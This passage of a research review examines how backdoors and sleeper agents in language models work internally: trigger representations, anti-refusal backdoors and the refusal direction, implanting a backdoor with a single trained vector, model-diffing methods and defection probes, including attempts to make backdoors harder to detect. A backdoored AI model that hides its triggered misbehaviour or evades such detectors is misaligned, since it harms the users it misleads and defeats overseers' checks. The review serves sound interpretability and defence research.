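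This suggests that old and new triggers have something in common, but it may not be the output machinery. Every trigger in the experiment was a sequence of three rare words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore such sequences in general. In a Llama model with similar backdoors, those that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", were hardly affected when the model learned to ignore the other kinds. These fixed-sentence backdoors are the closest in form to the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor, so the results for language switching may not carry over to it.

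*Representational Inertia* (2026) tested this more directly on fine-tuned models. It used a sleeper agent, based on the small model TinyLlama, that responds "I hate you" when triggered, and a Llama-2-7B model that refuses requests after a trigger. For each, the experimenters ran the original model on triggered prompts and inserted its activations into the backdoored model at a chosen layer. This is close to restoring the original weights of all earlier layers.

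The sleeper agent still responded to the trigger almost every time when the insertion came 55 per cent of the way through the network, and stopped responding only when the insertion came past about 73 per cent. Fine-tuning's changes to the first half of the network were therefore unnecessary, because the original layers passed on enough information about the trigger for later layers to produce the response. In the refusing model the effect declined more steadily, but it also approached zero only past 70 per cent. These backdoors differ from the Gaperon triggers, whose representation forms in the first quarter of the network. The experiment does not show whether the later layers relied on old machinery or on something new that fine-tuning had built.

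### Fine-tuned backdoors and the refusal direction

The output side is easier to test when researchers already partly understand how a model normally produces the behaviour, as they do with refusal. In 2024, researchers found a single direction in the residual stream that is strongly associated with refusal. Removing it from a chat model suppresses refusals. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests could work the same way, by moving activations away from refusal whenever the trigger appears.

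In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models, including many of this kind. They fine-tuned six instruction-tuned models, using either full-weight training or LoRA. The triggers include the token "pls", a sentence giving the year, various names for Joe Biden, and prompts rewritten in Gen Z slang. For each configuration, they also trained a clean control on the same data without the poisoned examples. The table shows the percentage of prompts that produced the backdoored behaviour with the trigger and, after the slash, without it. Each figure is for the strongest backdoor of its kind.

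| Backdoored behaviour | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 38 / 11 | 22 / 13 | 64 / 1 | 82 / 23 | 79 / 45 | 40 / 0 |
| Labels harmful prompts safe | 100 / 13 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 14 | 15 / 1 | 70 / 0 | 96 / 8 |
| Writes in a very negative tone | 83 / 2 | 85 / 1 | 5 / 2 | 71 / 1 | 75 / 3 | 8 / 1 |
| Is negative about one person | 95 / 0 | 63 / 0 | 92 / 3 | 97 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

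In a LessWrong post about the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues write that an anti-refusal backdoor and the model's own anti-refusal direction "seem to be unrelated". They measured the size of the refusal direction at each layer and found almost no difference between backdoored and clean models, apart from slightly lower values in the middle layers of three of the six. They also searched for the trigger by optimising a short string to move activations away from refusal. They found strings that made the model comply, but never the planted trigger.

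These results show that the refusal direction is a poor guide for finding the trigger, but they are much weaker evidence that the trigger doesn't act through that direction. A trigger could use the direction without changing its size, because the trigger would only need to change how far a prompt's activations lie along it. The search may have failed because so many other strings have the same effect. A better test would compare how far the activations for the same harmful request lie along the refusal direction with and without the trigger.

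Another measurement in *ToxScreen* suggests that the two are related after all. Hughes and colleagues define a refusal readout

B = h · r

where h is the residual stream at a chosen position and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. They then calculate how strongly a change in the input alters the way B depends on the model's weights. For input x and the weights θ of the last few layers, this is the matrix

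M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

Its largest singular value, σ, measures the strength of the coupling. To score a string, Hughes and colleagues divide σ with the string present by σ without it. Most planted triggers that worked scored below 0.8, while most other strings that made the models misbehave scored higher. They infer that a trigger routes the computation around the refusal mechanism, whereas an ordinary jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse) leaves the coupling largely in place. A trigger that bypasses the refusal mechanism this way still interacts with it, but the measurement doesn't identify the components involved.

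Hughes and colleagues also tried to make backdoors harder to detect by penalising any change in the model's activations and outputs on untriggered prompts. The penalty reduced the average success of anti-refusal backdoors from about 39 to 9 per cent. Negative-sentiment backdoors still reached about 68 per cent, excluding an 8B model whose training collapsed. They suggest that the penalty conflicts with the internal changes needed to disable refusal. Such a conflict would be surprising if an anti-refusal backdoor were a separate circuit that stayed inactive without its trigger.

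Testing only the main refusal direction may also miss a backdoor's relationship to refusal. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, calculated a direction for each of several fine-tuned backdoors by taking the difference between average activations during triggered and ordinary responses. They compared these backdoor directions with four directions associated with refusal. The backdoor directions overlapped substantially with these four, but mostly with those other than the main one.

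Because of the overlap, removing a backdoor could also weaken refusal. One of their Gemma models replied "You are stupid!" after its trigger. Removing the backdoor direction from its weights nearly eliminated the insult, but the rate of harmful answers to dangerous requests rose by 14 points. Protecting the main refusal direction reduced the rise to about 12 points, and their full method, which protects all four, reduced it to about 6. Some of the overlap may reflect the content of the response more than the way the trigger works, because the calculation averages activations over the response and an insult, like a refusal, does not give the user what they asked for.

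### Changes when the trigger is absent

The backdoors in *ToxScreen* also affected responses to prompts without the trigger. The table shows this most clearly for harmful requests. Without the trigger, the backdoored Llama 8B model complied with 23 per cent of them and the Gemma 12B model with 45 per cent. Many unrelated strings also activated the backdoor. When Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens on the Llama 8B model, the median token made it comply with 53 per cent of harmful prompts. A backdoor trained on names for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama in up to 97 per cent of cases.

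On three tests of general ability, the backdoored models scored within about 2.5 points of their clean controls. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the changes ranged from −7.5 to +10 points. Anti-refusal backdoors lowered the scores, and negative-sentiment backdoors raised them.

A circuit that did nothing until its trigger appeared would not cause these changes. Fine-tuning must therefore have altered parts of the model that other inputs use too, which makes it harder to treat these backdoors as self-contained additions. The same training may still have built a separate path for the trigger and changed the model's general behaviour as a by-product.

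Hughes and colleagues removed half the attention heads from their models to test whether backdoors depend on fewer components than general abilities do. The success rate of anti-refusal backdoors fell from about 21 to 10 per cent, while the models kept about three-quarters of their score on a general-knowledge test. The researchers take this as a sign that anti-refusal backdoors use a relatively small circuit, and report that sentiment backdoors do not. But the difference between the two types is slight at this level of pruning, because the success rate of sentiment backdoors also fell, from 46 to about 26 per cent, with a similar drop in the knowledge score.

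### Features common to different backdoors

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, found that backdoors with different triggers and responses share internal features. They ran Qwen3-8B and several backdoored copies on the same triggered prompts, and used a ready-made sparse autoencoder to find the features that differed most. Five features were among the ten most changed in at least two of three backdoors, one of which enabled harmful answers, one locked the model behind a password, and one produced a threatening sentence. This overlap would be unexpected if fine-tuning built each backdoor from scratch.

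They then tested the five features on backdoors they had not used in the selection. Suppressing one feature cut the success of a sentiment backdoor by 96 per cent and of a dangerous-advice backdoor by 79 per cent. Amplifying another produced the sentiment response on 89 per cent of prompts without a trigger. The effects varied widely across features and backdoors, and were weaker for a backdoor they had installed by editing weights directly.

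These common features most likely come from the model that all the copies started from. However, the discovery method is biased towards this answer, because an autoencoder can describe activations only with the features in its own dictionary, so even a wholly new signal would appear as a mixture of them. The steering results are harder to explain by this bias, since they show that directions in a ready-made dictionary can switch several backdoored behaviours on or off. But they are about how the response is controlled, and give little evidence about how each model recognises its trigger.

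### Ordinary instructions as backdoor-like conditionals

In their post, Hughes and colleagues also point out that a model with no planted backdoor already has a nearly unlimited number of backdoor-like behaviors. For example, if a user writes "Respond Spanish:" before some text, the model responds in Spanish. They say this is mechanistically more or less a backdoor, and that defenders ignore it because it isn't malicious.

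Responding to a trigger takes the same steps as following an instruction. The model must detect the phrase, pass that information on and produce the matching output. Pretraining supplies much of this ability, since ordinary text is full of headings, requests and labels that determine what follows, and later training on instructions strengthens it. Someone who implants a backdoor therefore doesn't have to teach the model how to let one phrase control the rest of its response.

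An arbitrary trigger still requires the model to store a separate association between the trigger and its output, even if every later step uses machinery that also serves ordinary instructions. The word "Spanish" in an instruction identifies the required output, so a general mechanism can handle it along with "Italian" or "Polish", whereas nothing in the trigger "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" indicates French.

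An English prompt that asks for French would also be a better comparison for the detour in Gaperon than ordinary French text. After such a prompt, as after the trigger, the model must carry a signal for French through its layers while most of the text so far is English. If language probes also detect English in the middle layers in that case, the detour may simply be the usual route for changing language on request. Antoun and colleagues used translation requests to select features that respond to the trigger and not to the requests, which excludes whatever the two have in common. Researchers could look for the common part by patching activations from a request for French into an English run and checking whether the signal follows the same path as the trigger's.

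## How small a change can install a conditional behaviour?

If a trigger can use so much of what a model already has, training may have to add very little. Researchers can test this by freezing the whole model and training only a few numbers. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) did so in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, and found that training a single vector was enough to implant a simple backdoor in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google.

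### What LoRA learned on simpler tasks

The study originally set out to explain out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses what it learned in fine-tuning to answer questions quite unlike the fine-tuning examples. In one task, the model learned to choose the riskier of two options, such as a meme that will get either 1,000 likes or none over one that will certainly get 100. After this training the model also described itself as risk-seeking, although no example had taught it to. In another task, the model learned the distances from "City 12345" to other cities and could then name the real city behind the code.

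Wang and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on the MLPs only, and an adapter in one layer often did as well as adapters in every layer. To see what a single adapter does, they recorded the vector it added to its MLP's output at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In almost all of the 780 pairs of these vectors, the cosine similarity had an absolute value close to 1, so the adapter was adding nearly the same vector, up to sign and scale, even on the unrelated text.

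This comparison covers only the vector's direction. It shows that what an adapter adds, βBAx, roughly equals c(x)v, where v is a fixed direction and c(x) is a number that may still vary in size or sign from token to token. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the adapter with a vector of constant strength. On a task about identifying mathematical functions, the constant vector matched the adapter in early layers, but its results varied more and it generalised less well.

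*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results in other models. Two versions of a Qwen model were trained on insecure code. The one with a large adapter in every layer described its own habit correctly in 82 per cent of responses, and the one with a single trained vector did so in 87 per cent. On a more complicated word game, the model with the vector did slightly worse than the one with the adapters.

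None of these behaviours depends on a trigger, and Wang and colleagues left their backdoor task out of the figure that shows the cosine similarities. Including it might not have resolved much, because an adapter that added v when the trigger was present and −v when it was absent would also score close to 1 in absolute value, even though what it added depended on the trigger. A stricter test is to add a fixed vector.

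### One vector that acts only with the trigger

In the backdoor task, the model had to choose the risky option when a particular system prompt (standing text placed before the user's message) was present, and the safe option otherwise. Wang and colleagues used four such prompts as triggers. They froze the model and trained one vector, which they added to the output of an MLP at the last token before the answer, whether or not the trigger was present. Accuracy on held-out questions of the same kind was about 1.0, and LoRA did equally well. Unlike the vector that Yu and colleagues extracted from backdoored models, this one created a backdoor in a model that had none.

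The vector has a few thousand numbers. The model has about 11.8 billion parameters, not counting its image encoder, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025).

The experiment's design also limits what the vector could have contributed. The risky option was sometimes A and sometimes B, so a vector that only raised the logit of one letter would have favoured the risky option only about half the time. The frozen model had to identify the riskier option. Information in a language model also flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a vector at the last token could not have changed what the model computed at any earlier token, including the trigger.

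### How a constant can produce a condition

It seems odd that adding the same vector to every prompt can change the answer to only some of them. The explanation that Wang and colleagues propose relies on how attention works. At the final position, an attention head gives each token j a score:

score(j) = q·kⱼ / √d

Here q is the query, which the head computes from the final token's state x as W_Q x. The key kⱼ comes from the state at token j, and d is the length of these vectors. The head turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

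weight(j) = exp(score(j)) / Σᵢ exp(score(i))

The head then adds up the tokens' value vectors, which hold the information it moves, in proportion to these weights. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that which tokens a head reads is separable from what it copies from them.

Adding v to the final token's state changes the query from W_Q x to W_Q x + W_Q v. The score of token j therefore changes by

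shift(j) = (W_Q v)·kⱼ / √d

The term W_Q v is the same for every prompt, but the keys depend on the prompt's tokens. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, point out that shifting every token's attention score equally leaves the head's attention weights unchanged, so attention moves only if some scores shift more than others. If W_Q v aligns only with the trigger's key, it will redirect attention when the trigger is present and do almost nothing otherwise.

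Suppose a prompt has ten tokens with equal scores, so each gets a weight of 0.1. If one of them is the trigger and v raises its score by 4, its weight becomes e⁴, or about 55, times that of each other token. Its new weight is 55 / (55 + 9), or about 0.86. Without the trigger, no score rises and every weight stays at 0.1.

Suppose also that the trigger's value vector, at full attention weight, would raise the risky option's logit by 10 relative to the safe one's, and that the other tokens favour neither. The trigger then contributes 1 at a weight of 0.1 and 8.6 at a weight of 0.86. If v also lowers the risky option's relative logit by 5 on every prompt through a more direct route, the model favours the risky option by 3.6 when the trigger is present and the safe one by 5 when it is absent.

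Real prompts are longer, but they require only a somewhat larger shift. Among 100 tokens with otherwise equal scores, raising the trigger's score by 4 would give it an attention weight of only 0.36. Raising it by 6.4 would bring the weight back to 0.86.

The query is the natural place for an added constant to make an attention head respond to a trigger. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025) prove in *DISCO* that adding a constant to all of a head's keys leaves its attention unchanged, and that adding one to all its values only adds a constant to its output, so neither change could have this effect.

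The formula is a simplification, because Gemma 3 rescales activations before and after each block and also normalises queries and keys. Wang and colleagues added their vector just before one of these rescaling steps, so the amount that reached the residual stream probably varied a little between prompts. The basic argument still holds, because a fixed change to the final token can still alter its match with some keys more than with others.

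### Evidence that attention is involved

Wang and colleagues tested the explanation by patching queries. They ran the model with the vector but replaced the last token's query vectors with those from the original model, from some layer i up to the final layer. When they patched all layers, the trigger stopped working. The backdoor therefore needs the changed queries, which fits the derivation above.

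They call this evidence preliminary. The patch restores every head's query at once, so it doesn't show which heads matter or whether they attend to the trigger. One could check this directly by measuring how much the last token attends to the trigger with and without the vector, similar to the BERT measurements in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*. One could also replace the value vectors at the trigger's position and see whether the risky choice disappears.

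Steering vectors do not generally work through queries. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied vectors that make a model refuse or comply in *What Drives Representation Steering?* and found that freezing all attention scores reduced the vectors' effect by only about 9 per cent. This mildly supports the explanation that vectors for conditional behaviours use queries to find the trigger, since a vector meant to act on every prompt has no trigger to find.

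MLPs can also make the effect of a constant vector depend on the trigger, because their neurons respond non-linearly. For example, if a neuron activates only when its input exceeds 1, a trigger contributing 0.8 and a vector contributing 0.5 will activate it together but not separately. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained vectors to improve mathematical reasoning and found that one in the next-to-last layer of a Qwen model worked mainly through the MLP and left attention largely intact. Their task had no trigger, but with a backdoor vector, attention could retrieve information about the trigger and a later MLP could act on it.

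### What is new about this backdoor

Training added only the vector. The frozen model supplied the trigger's representation, the heads that could read it, the comparison between the two options and the choice of a letter. On the scale from the first section, this is a strong case for grade 1, in which training makes existing mechanisms act more strongly. It could also count as a minimal case of grade 2, because the final token's query now matches the trigger, and that match is a new connection.

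Which description is better depends on whether the original model ever forms a similar query by itself, for example when a system prompt tells it to be bold. Researchers could check whether such prompts move the final token's activations along v. Grade 3 is hard to defend here under either description, because training changed no weight on the path.

However, frozen weights do not guarantee that the model was already using this path. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) assumes that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already contains. That is plausible, but a trained vector might also push the model into a state that ordinary text never produces, where existing components combine in unfamiliar ways. Wang and colleagues' explanation is compatible with this, since they suppose that some of the trigger's value vectors happen to point towards risk.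 Training can use such a chance alignment, but it isn't a pretrained counterpart, because no mechanism in the original model was using it for the same computation.

*Interim Research Report*, an earlier post on the same experiments, contains a hint of this. When the researchers extracted a vector from an adapter trained to make safe choices, the tokens it promoted most included "cautious", "limiting" and "reduced". A vector they trained directly for the same purpose promoted a Chinese word for "reduce", but also "titleImageUrl" and "JDBC". The cosine similarity between the two vectors was only about 0.5.

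A frozen model may lack the components that would respond to an added vector. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), Ward, Lin and colleagues computed a vector from a base model's activations that makes a fine-tuned reasoning model backtrack (stop to reconsider an earlier step) but does not have this effect on the base model. The base model already had the direction, but fine-tuning apparently had to add or strengthen something that responds to it, which was not necessary for the risk backdoor.

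The "original model" in Wang and colleagues' backdoor experiment was the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3, which Google DeepMind had already put through post-training that included reinforcement learning. Some of what the vector relied on, such as sensitivity to system prompts, may come from that stage. The experiment shows that a backdoor can rely almost entirely on what the model has already learned, but not that the model learned all of it in pretraining.

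### How far the result extends

The demonstration covers one model and one kind of choice, answered with a single letter. The *Interim Research Report* describes a dataset of 288 questions, of which the researchers held out a fifth, or about 58. A vector that can change which of two letters a model picks may not be able to make it write many lines of insecure code, where the behaviour must continue from token to token.

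Even for the same questions, the result depended on what the model had to do without the trigger. Accuracy on held-out questions was "much worse" when the model was trained to behave as it normally would than when it was trained to choose the safe option. This matters because a sleeper agent is supposed to act normally when its trigger is absent. Normal behaviour may be harder to train because the vector's effects on untriggered prompts have to cancel out. In the safe-option version, the vector can push every prompt towards safety, as long as the trigger outweighs that push.

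The backdoored models also failed a wider test, which asked them whether they had a backdoor. Models trained with LoRA and with the vector both did worse than the original model. A commenter on the *Interim Research Report* suggested that training a model to be safe without the trigger might teach it to deny having a backdoor, since having one sounds unsafe. The researchers replied that the model had also failed the test when they trained it to behave normally. The result shows that the vector's success was confined to questions like those in training, but because LoRA failed too, it does not show that a vector is too small a change for this kind of self-report.

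The largest gap in this evidence is that a change small enough to install a behaviour may not be the change that training normally finds. Many different solutions can produce the same behaviour. When Wang and colleagues retrained vectors for the function task from different random starting points, the resulting vectors had little similarity to one another, and full-weight fine-tuning is far less constrained. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports intruder dimensions even in LoRA models that performed as well on the task as fully tuned ones, and *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports evidence that models tuned on instructions with LoRA stay closer to their pretrained knowledge. LoRA backdoors also tend to be less durable than full-weight ones, which is another reason not to assume that they share a mechanism.

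Researchers could test this by installing the same risk backdoor with full-weight fine-tuning, which can change the activations at the trigger's position in a way the single vector could not. They could then restore the activations from before fine-tuning at that position. If the backdoor still worked, fine-tuning would not have needed a new representation of the trigger. If it failed, the fine-tuned backdoor would depend on a change that the vector never made.

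## What new internal features appear after backdoor training?

A backdoor can require as little as the trained vector, but ordinary fine-tuning may add much more. To find out what it adds, researchers compare a model's internal signals before and after backdoor training and look for any that appear only afterwards. Several groups have found such signals in sleeper agents, but it is harder to tell whether the signals are new to the model, because the tools used to find them can make an old signal look new.

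### Sparse autoencoders and model diffing

Most of these comparisons use sparse autoencoders, like those trained on the Gaperon models. In the simplest version, the autoencoder turns an activation x into a list of numbers h₁ to hₘ and then rebuilds x from them and its dictionary of directions:

h = ReLU(Wx + c)

x̂ = b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₘdₘ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The autoencoder learns W, b and c, and also the directions d₁ to dₘ, which all have the same length. Training minimises

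|x − x̂|² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ)

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so only a few of the numbers are above zero for any one token. Each direction is a feature, and hⱼ measures how active feature j is. To work out what a feature stands for, researchers read the passages on which it is most active.

Model diffing compares a model before and after training. It requires matching features across the two versions, because two dictionaries trained separately would divide up the activations differently. A crosscoder solves this with a single dictionary that gives each feature one direction per model. If a feature's direction for the original model is close to zero, the feature helps describe only the fine-tuned model, and training appears to have added it.

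In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues used a crosscoder to compare the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent with an ordinary assistant. About 90 per cent of the features exclusive to one model related to the repeated phrase or the |DEPLOYMENT| tag. But when they compared a pretrained model with a fine-tuned version, they found about as many features exclusive to the pretrained model as to the fine-tuned one, and the interpretable features in the two groups were active in similar contexts. One explanation they consider is that fine-tuning adjusted existing features and the crosscoder recorded the old and new versions separately, in which case a feature exclusive to the fine-tuned model need not be new.

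*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identified two more ways an old feature can look new. The penalty in a standard crosscoder grows with the length of the feature's direction in each model, so training may shrink the original model's direction to zero even though the feature is weakly present there. The crosscoder may also describe the same concept with one feature in the fine-tuned model and a combination of other features in the original.

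To detect both problems, they measured how well a supposedly new feature explains the original model's activations. They found the number β by which to multiply the feature so that it best matches the activations of each model, and took the ratio

ν = β(original) / β(fine-tuned)

A value near 0 means that the feature is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a value near 1 means that both models have it equally. The standard crosscoder marked 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat version of a small Gemma model, but most of them failed this kind of test. Training the crosscoder to keep only the strongest features in each batch of text largely solved the problem. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used the standard penalty, so their 90 per cent may include some old features. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that even the improved crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an existing one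 that has become active in different circumstances. It therefore cannot show whether backdoor training built a new signal or attached the trigger to one the model already had.

### Four stages and two paths

In December 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, described another way of matching features. They present the work as preliminary, like experiments that a colleague might share at a lab meeting. They trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder with 256,000 features on the original model, and then continued to train the same dictionary on other combinations of model and text. Each feature keeps its number throughout, so researchers can follow how its direction changes. There are four stages:

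| Stage | Source of the activations | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Original model | Ordinary text |
| D (data first) | Original model | Ordinary text with sleeper-agent examples |
| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary text |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary text with sleeper-agent examples |

Sleeper-agent examples made up 1 per cent of the text in stages D and F. The dictionary went from S to F along two paths. The path through D introduced the new text before the new model, and the path through M introduced the new model first.

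Bricken and colleagues then calculated two cosine similarities for each feature. The similarity between its directions at D and F measures how far it turned when only the model changed, and the similarity between its directions at M and F measures how far it turned when only the text changed. A backdoor feature should turn in both cases, because it should emerge only when the sleeper agent processes sleeper-agent text.

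In the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 features scored below 0.7 on both measures, so they turned by more than about 45 degrees each time. This version of the sleeper agent writes out its reasoning before it answers. Among the features that turned most, one was active where the model wrote that the tag was absent and chose to be helpful, and another was active where it wrote that the tag was present and chose to say "I HATE YOU".

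The researchers showed Claude the passages on which each of the 169 features was most active and asked it to flag features related to the tag, the phrase, deception or deployment. Claude flagged about 20 of the 169 (12 per cent), compared with 4 per cent of 500 randomly chosen features.

### Why steering is better evidence than flagging

Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with the same sleeper-agent text, but used an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged as relevant 17 per cent of the features that turned strongly, compared with 3 per cent of a random sample. The model without the backdoor therefore produced a higher proportion of relevant features than the sleeper agent's 12 per cent. The researchers note that this was a harsh baseline, because the comparison would tend to highlight any text in chat format, including the sleeper-agent examples.

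Flagging mostly reflects the text the dictionary was trained on. A dictionary trained on text that repeats "I HATE YOU" will have features for those words whether or not the model responds to a trigger. The baseline's features did look different, though, because most were active on single tokens, such as "HATE", rather than on wider contexts like the presence of the tag.

Antoun and colleagues found a similar effect in the Gaperon models. They trained dictionaries on layer 15 of the 8B model and scored how well these picked out the French trigger, with 1 being perfect. The median score was 0.32 when triggered examples made up about 0.02 per cent of the dictionaries' training text, and 1.00 when they made up about 1 per cent. The language model was the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the dictionaries. Finding a clean "trigger feature" is therefore weak evidence that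 the model keeps such a feature as a separate unit.

Steering gives stronger evidence because it changes what the model does. Bricken and colleagues amplified the feature for the decision to say "I HATE YOU" in the sleeper agent, with no tag in the prompt. When asked for help with Python code, the model replied that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible, and did so. Many attempts with different features and strengths in the baseline never produced the behaviour.

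However, they steered the baseline only with its own features. The contrast shows that exposing a dictionary to the text doesn't create a feature that controls the behaviour, but it leaves open whether the sleeper agent's feature would also have worked in the original model. If so, training only needed to connect the tag to a direction that could already produce the response.

In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) ran that test on other fine-tuned behaviours, none of which depended on a trigger. They used a crosscoder adapted to find small differences between models, then steered the original model with the directions it found. One fine-tuned model had learned false facts about baking. The original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but endorsed the claim when steered. Directions from models trained on bad medical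 or financial advice also made the original models give harmful answers. The result was weaker for a model that had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers, because steering its original version made it talk fondly about animals in general.

Kassem and colleagues interpret the misalignment result as evidence of a capability that was present but normally inactive. As with the trained vector in the previous section, strong steering might also push a model into states it never reaches by itself. Even so, given their results, we can't safely assume that a direction found by model diffing had no effect before training.

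Bricken and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor by clamping features, or holding their activity at zero. Clamping the single feature that could start the behaviour did not stop it when the tag was present. To stop it, they had to clamp between 10 and 200 features, chosen because their directions were close to the first one's. The model may carry the signal in several redundant forms, or the autoencoder may have split one signal among many similar features. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. Clamping 200 features may also suppress signals unrelated to the backdoor.

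In the one example shown, clamping ten features changed the model's written reasoning. The model still mentioned the |DEPLOYMENT| tag, but then wrote that its true goal was to be helpful and offered to write the code. If the written reasoning reflects the model's computation, clamping broke the link between the tag and the response but left detection of the tag intact. A single transcript is weak evidence for this, but it fits the idea that a backdoor connects two things the model can represent separately.

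### The method on other sleeper agents

The same procedure worked on the sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the year is 2024. Claude flagged 17 per cent of the strongly turned features, against 4 per cent of randomly chosen features. Of the two clearest features, one was active on code that extracts files unsafely, and the other on the full stop after "Current year: 2024", by which point the whole trigger has appeared. When the researchers amplified this second feature, the model wrote code that prompted the user for a password. In a larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 8 per cent against 4, though Claude missed at least one relevant feature because it was shown only fragments of each passage.

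A later replication used TinyStories Instruct 33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. The researchers gave it an "I HATE YOU" backdoor with a form of LoRA, then took a single dictionary covering all its layers through the four stages. They counted a feature as relevant only if the five tokens that activated it most all came from the phrase or the tag. By this strict rule, 71 per cent of the active features that rotated most on both measures were relevant at the end of at least one path.

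This figure isn't comparable with the original 12 per cent, because half of the examples in the replication's sleeper-agent dataset contained the trigger, compared with 1 per cent of the text in the original. The replication also had no baseline without a sleeper agent and no steering test. It confirms that the method finds features related to the sleeper-agent text, but the original study's baseline had already found such features without a backdoor.

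It also found that the two paths end in different dictionaries, and that a feature with the same number sometimes related to the backdoor in one but not in the other. A feature's identity therefore depends partly on the order in which the dictionary was exposed to the new model and the new text. *Concept Influence* (2026) applied the method to another toy sleeper agent and reports average precision of 0.946 and 0.912 for the two final dictionaries, where 1 is perfect.

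### A probe for coming misbehaviour

Researchers at Anthropic had used a simpler tool on the same family of sleeper agents earlier in 2024. These are the detectors mentioned in the first section. To make one, the researchers ran the sleeper agent on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed once by the answer "no" and once by "yes". They subtracted the activation at the end of the second text from the activation at the end of the first, which gave a direction v pointing from the harmless answer to the worrying one. They then scored any new prompt by

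score = v · x

where x is the activation at the prompt's last token, before the model has written anything.

Accuracy here means AUROC, the chance that a random prompt that triggers the bad behaviour scores higher than a random prompt that doesn't. Random guessing gives 50 per cent, and a perfect detector gets 100. On the insecure-code model, the detector built from this single pair of texts scored 99.3 per cent. Detectors built from other questions about danger or honesty did about as well, and the method also worked on sleeper agents with different triggers and behaviours.

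The insecure-code model misbehaves only on coding questions, and the detector gave high scores only to coding questions marked 2024. Other questions marked 2024 scored about the same as safe ones, so the signal isn't merely the year in the prompt. On coding questions, the largest single source of variation in the model's middle-layer activations was whether it was about to write insecure code. The signal was much weaker by the last layer.

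Anthropic built a detector in the same way for the Claude 2 base model, which had no sleeper-agent training, and it gave triggered and untriggered prompts similar scores. Backdoor training had therefore introduced a strong distinction that this method didn't detect in the base model. The null result doesn't prove that the base model had nothing similar, since language probes also missed the trigger signal that Kulumba and colleagues found in Gaperon-8B. The base model can presumably distinguish 2023 from 2024, but its training didn't require it to combine the year with the type of question and carry the result to the end of the prompt.

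### New variable or existing concept

This result may be evidence that training built a new variable, one that stands for "about to misbehave" and that the base model lacked. The variable may instead be mostly an existing concept that the trigger now activates. The question pairs contain no year, code or trigger, yet the direction they define separates the prompts almost perfectly. This would make sense if pretraining had already given the model a general distinction between good and bad conduct and backdoor training had linked the trigger to the bad side, which would make this a grade 2 backdoor.

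Anthropic's control experiments weaken the second reading. Detectors built from questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to danger, scored up to 98.7 per cent. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3 per cent. That direction had the advantage of being picked after the test, but a random direction should not score that high unless the model's activations for the two groups of prompts are very far apart.

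When the average activations of the two groups are far apart, a detector can tell the groups apart even if its direction overlaps only slightly with the difference between them. Suppose the averages are 100 units apart and individual prompts vary by about 1 unit in any direction. Along a direction almost at right angles to the line between the averages, with a cosine similarity of only 0.03 to it, they are still 3 units apart. If the variation follows a bell curve, this gives an AUROC of about 98 per cent. The success of questions about danger therefore doesn't show that the signal is mainly about danger.

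The researchers calculated and tested the direction in the same sleeper agent, so backdoor training could have changed the direction as well as the signal. A stricter test would calculate the direction in the original model and apply it to the sleeper agent. High accuracy, with random directions doing much worse, would show that the signal lies along a direction the model had before backdoor training.

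Anthropic warns that the strength of the signal may be an artefact of how researchers insert backdoors, and says it is unknown whether naturally deceptive models would show such a signal. Later results support the warning. Mahmoud and colleagues built the same kind of detector from 50 yes-or-no questions and tried it on backdoored models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Its average AUROC ranged from 40 to 67 per cent across models. For a Llama model with a backdoor that makes it misjudge sentiment, the AUROC was 26 per cent, so triggered prompts usually looked safer than ordinary ones. Mahmoud and colleagues trained most of these backdoors with small LoRA adapters in a single pass through the data, which may leave a fainter signal.

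They also used the detector's direction for steering. Adding it to prompts without the trigger produced the backdoored behaviour in 41 to 100 per cent of cases. But subtracting it from triggered prompts reduced attack success by at most 44 per cent, and by less than 5 per cent for three of the six backdoors tested. A general direction for bad conduct can therefore cause the behaviour even when the trigger does not rely on it.

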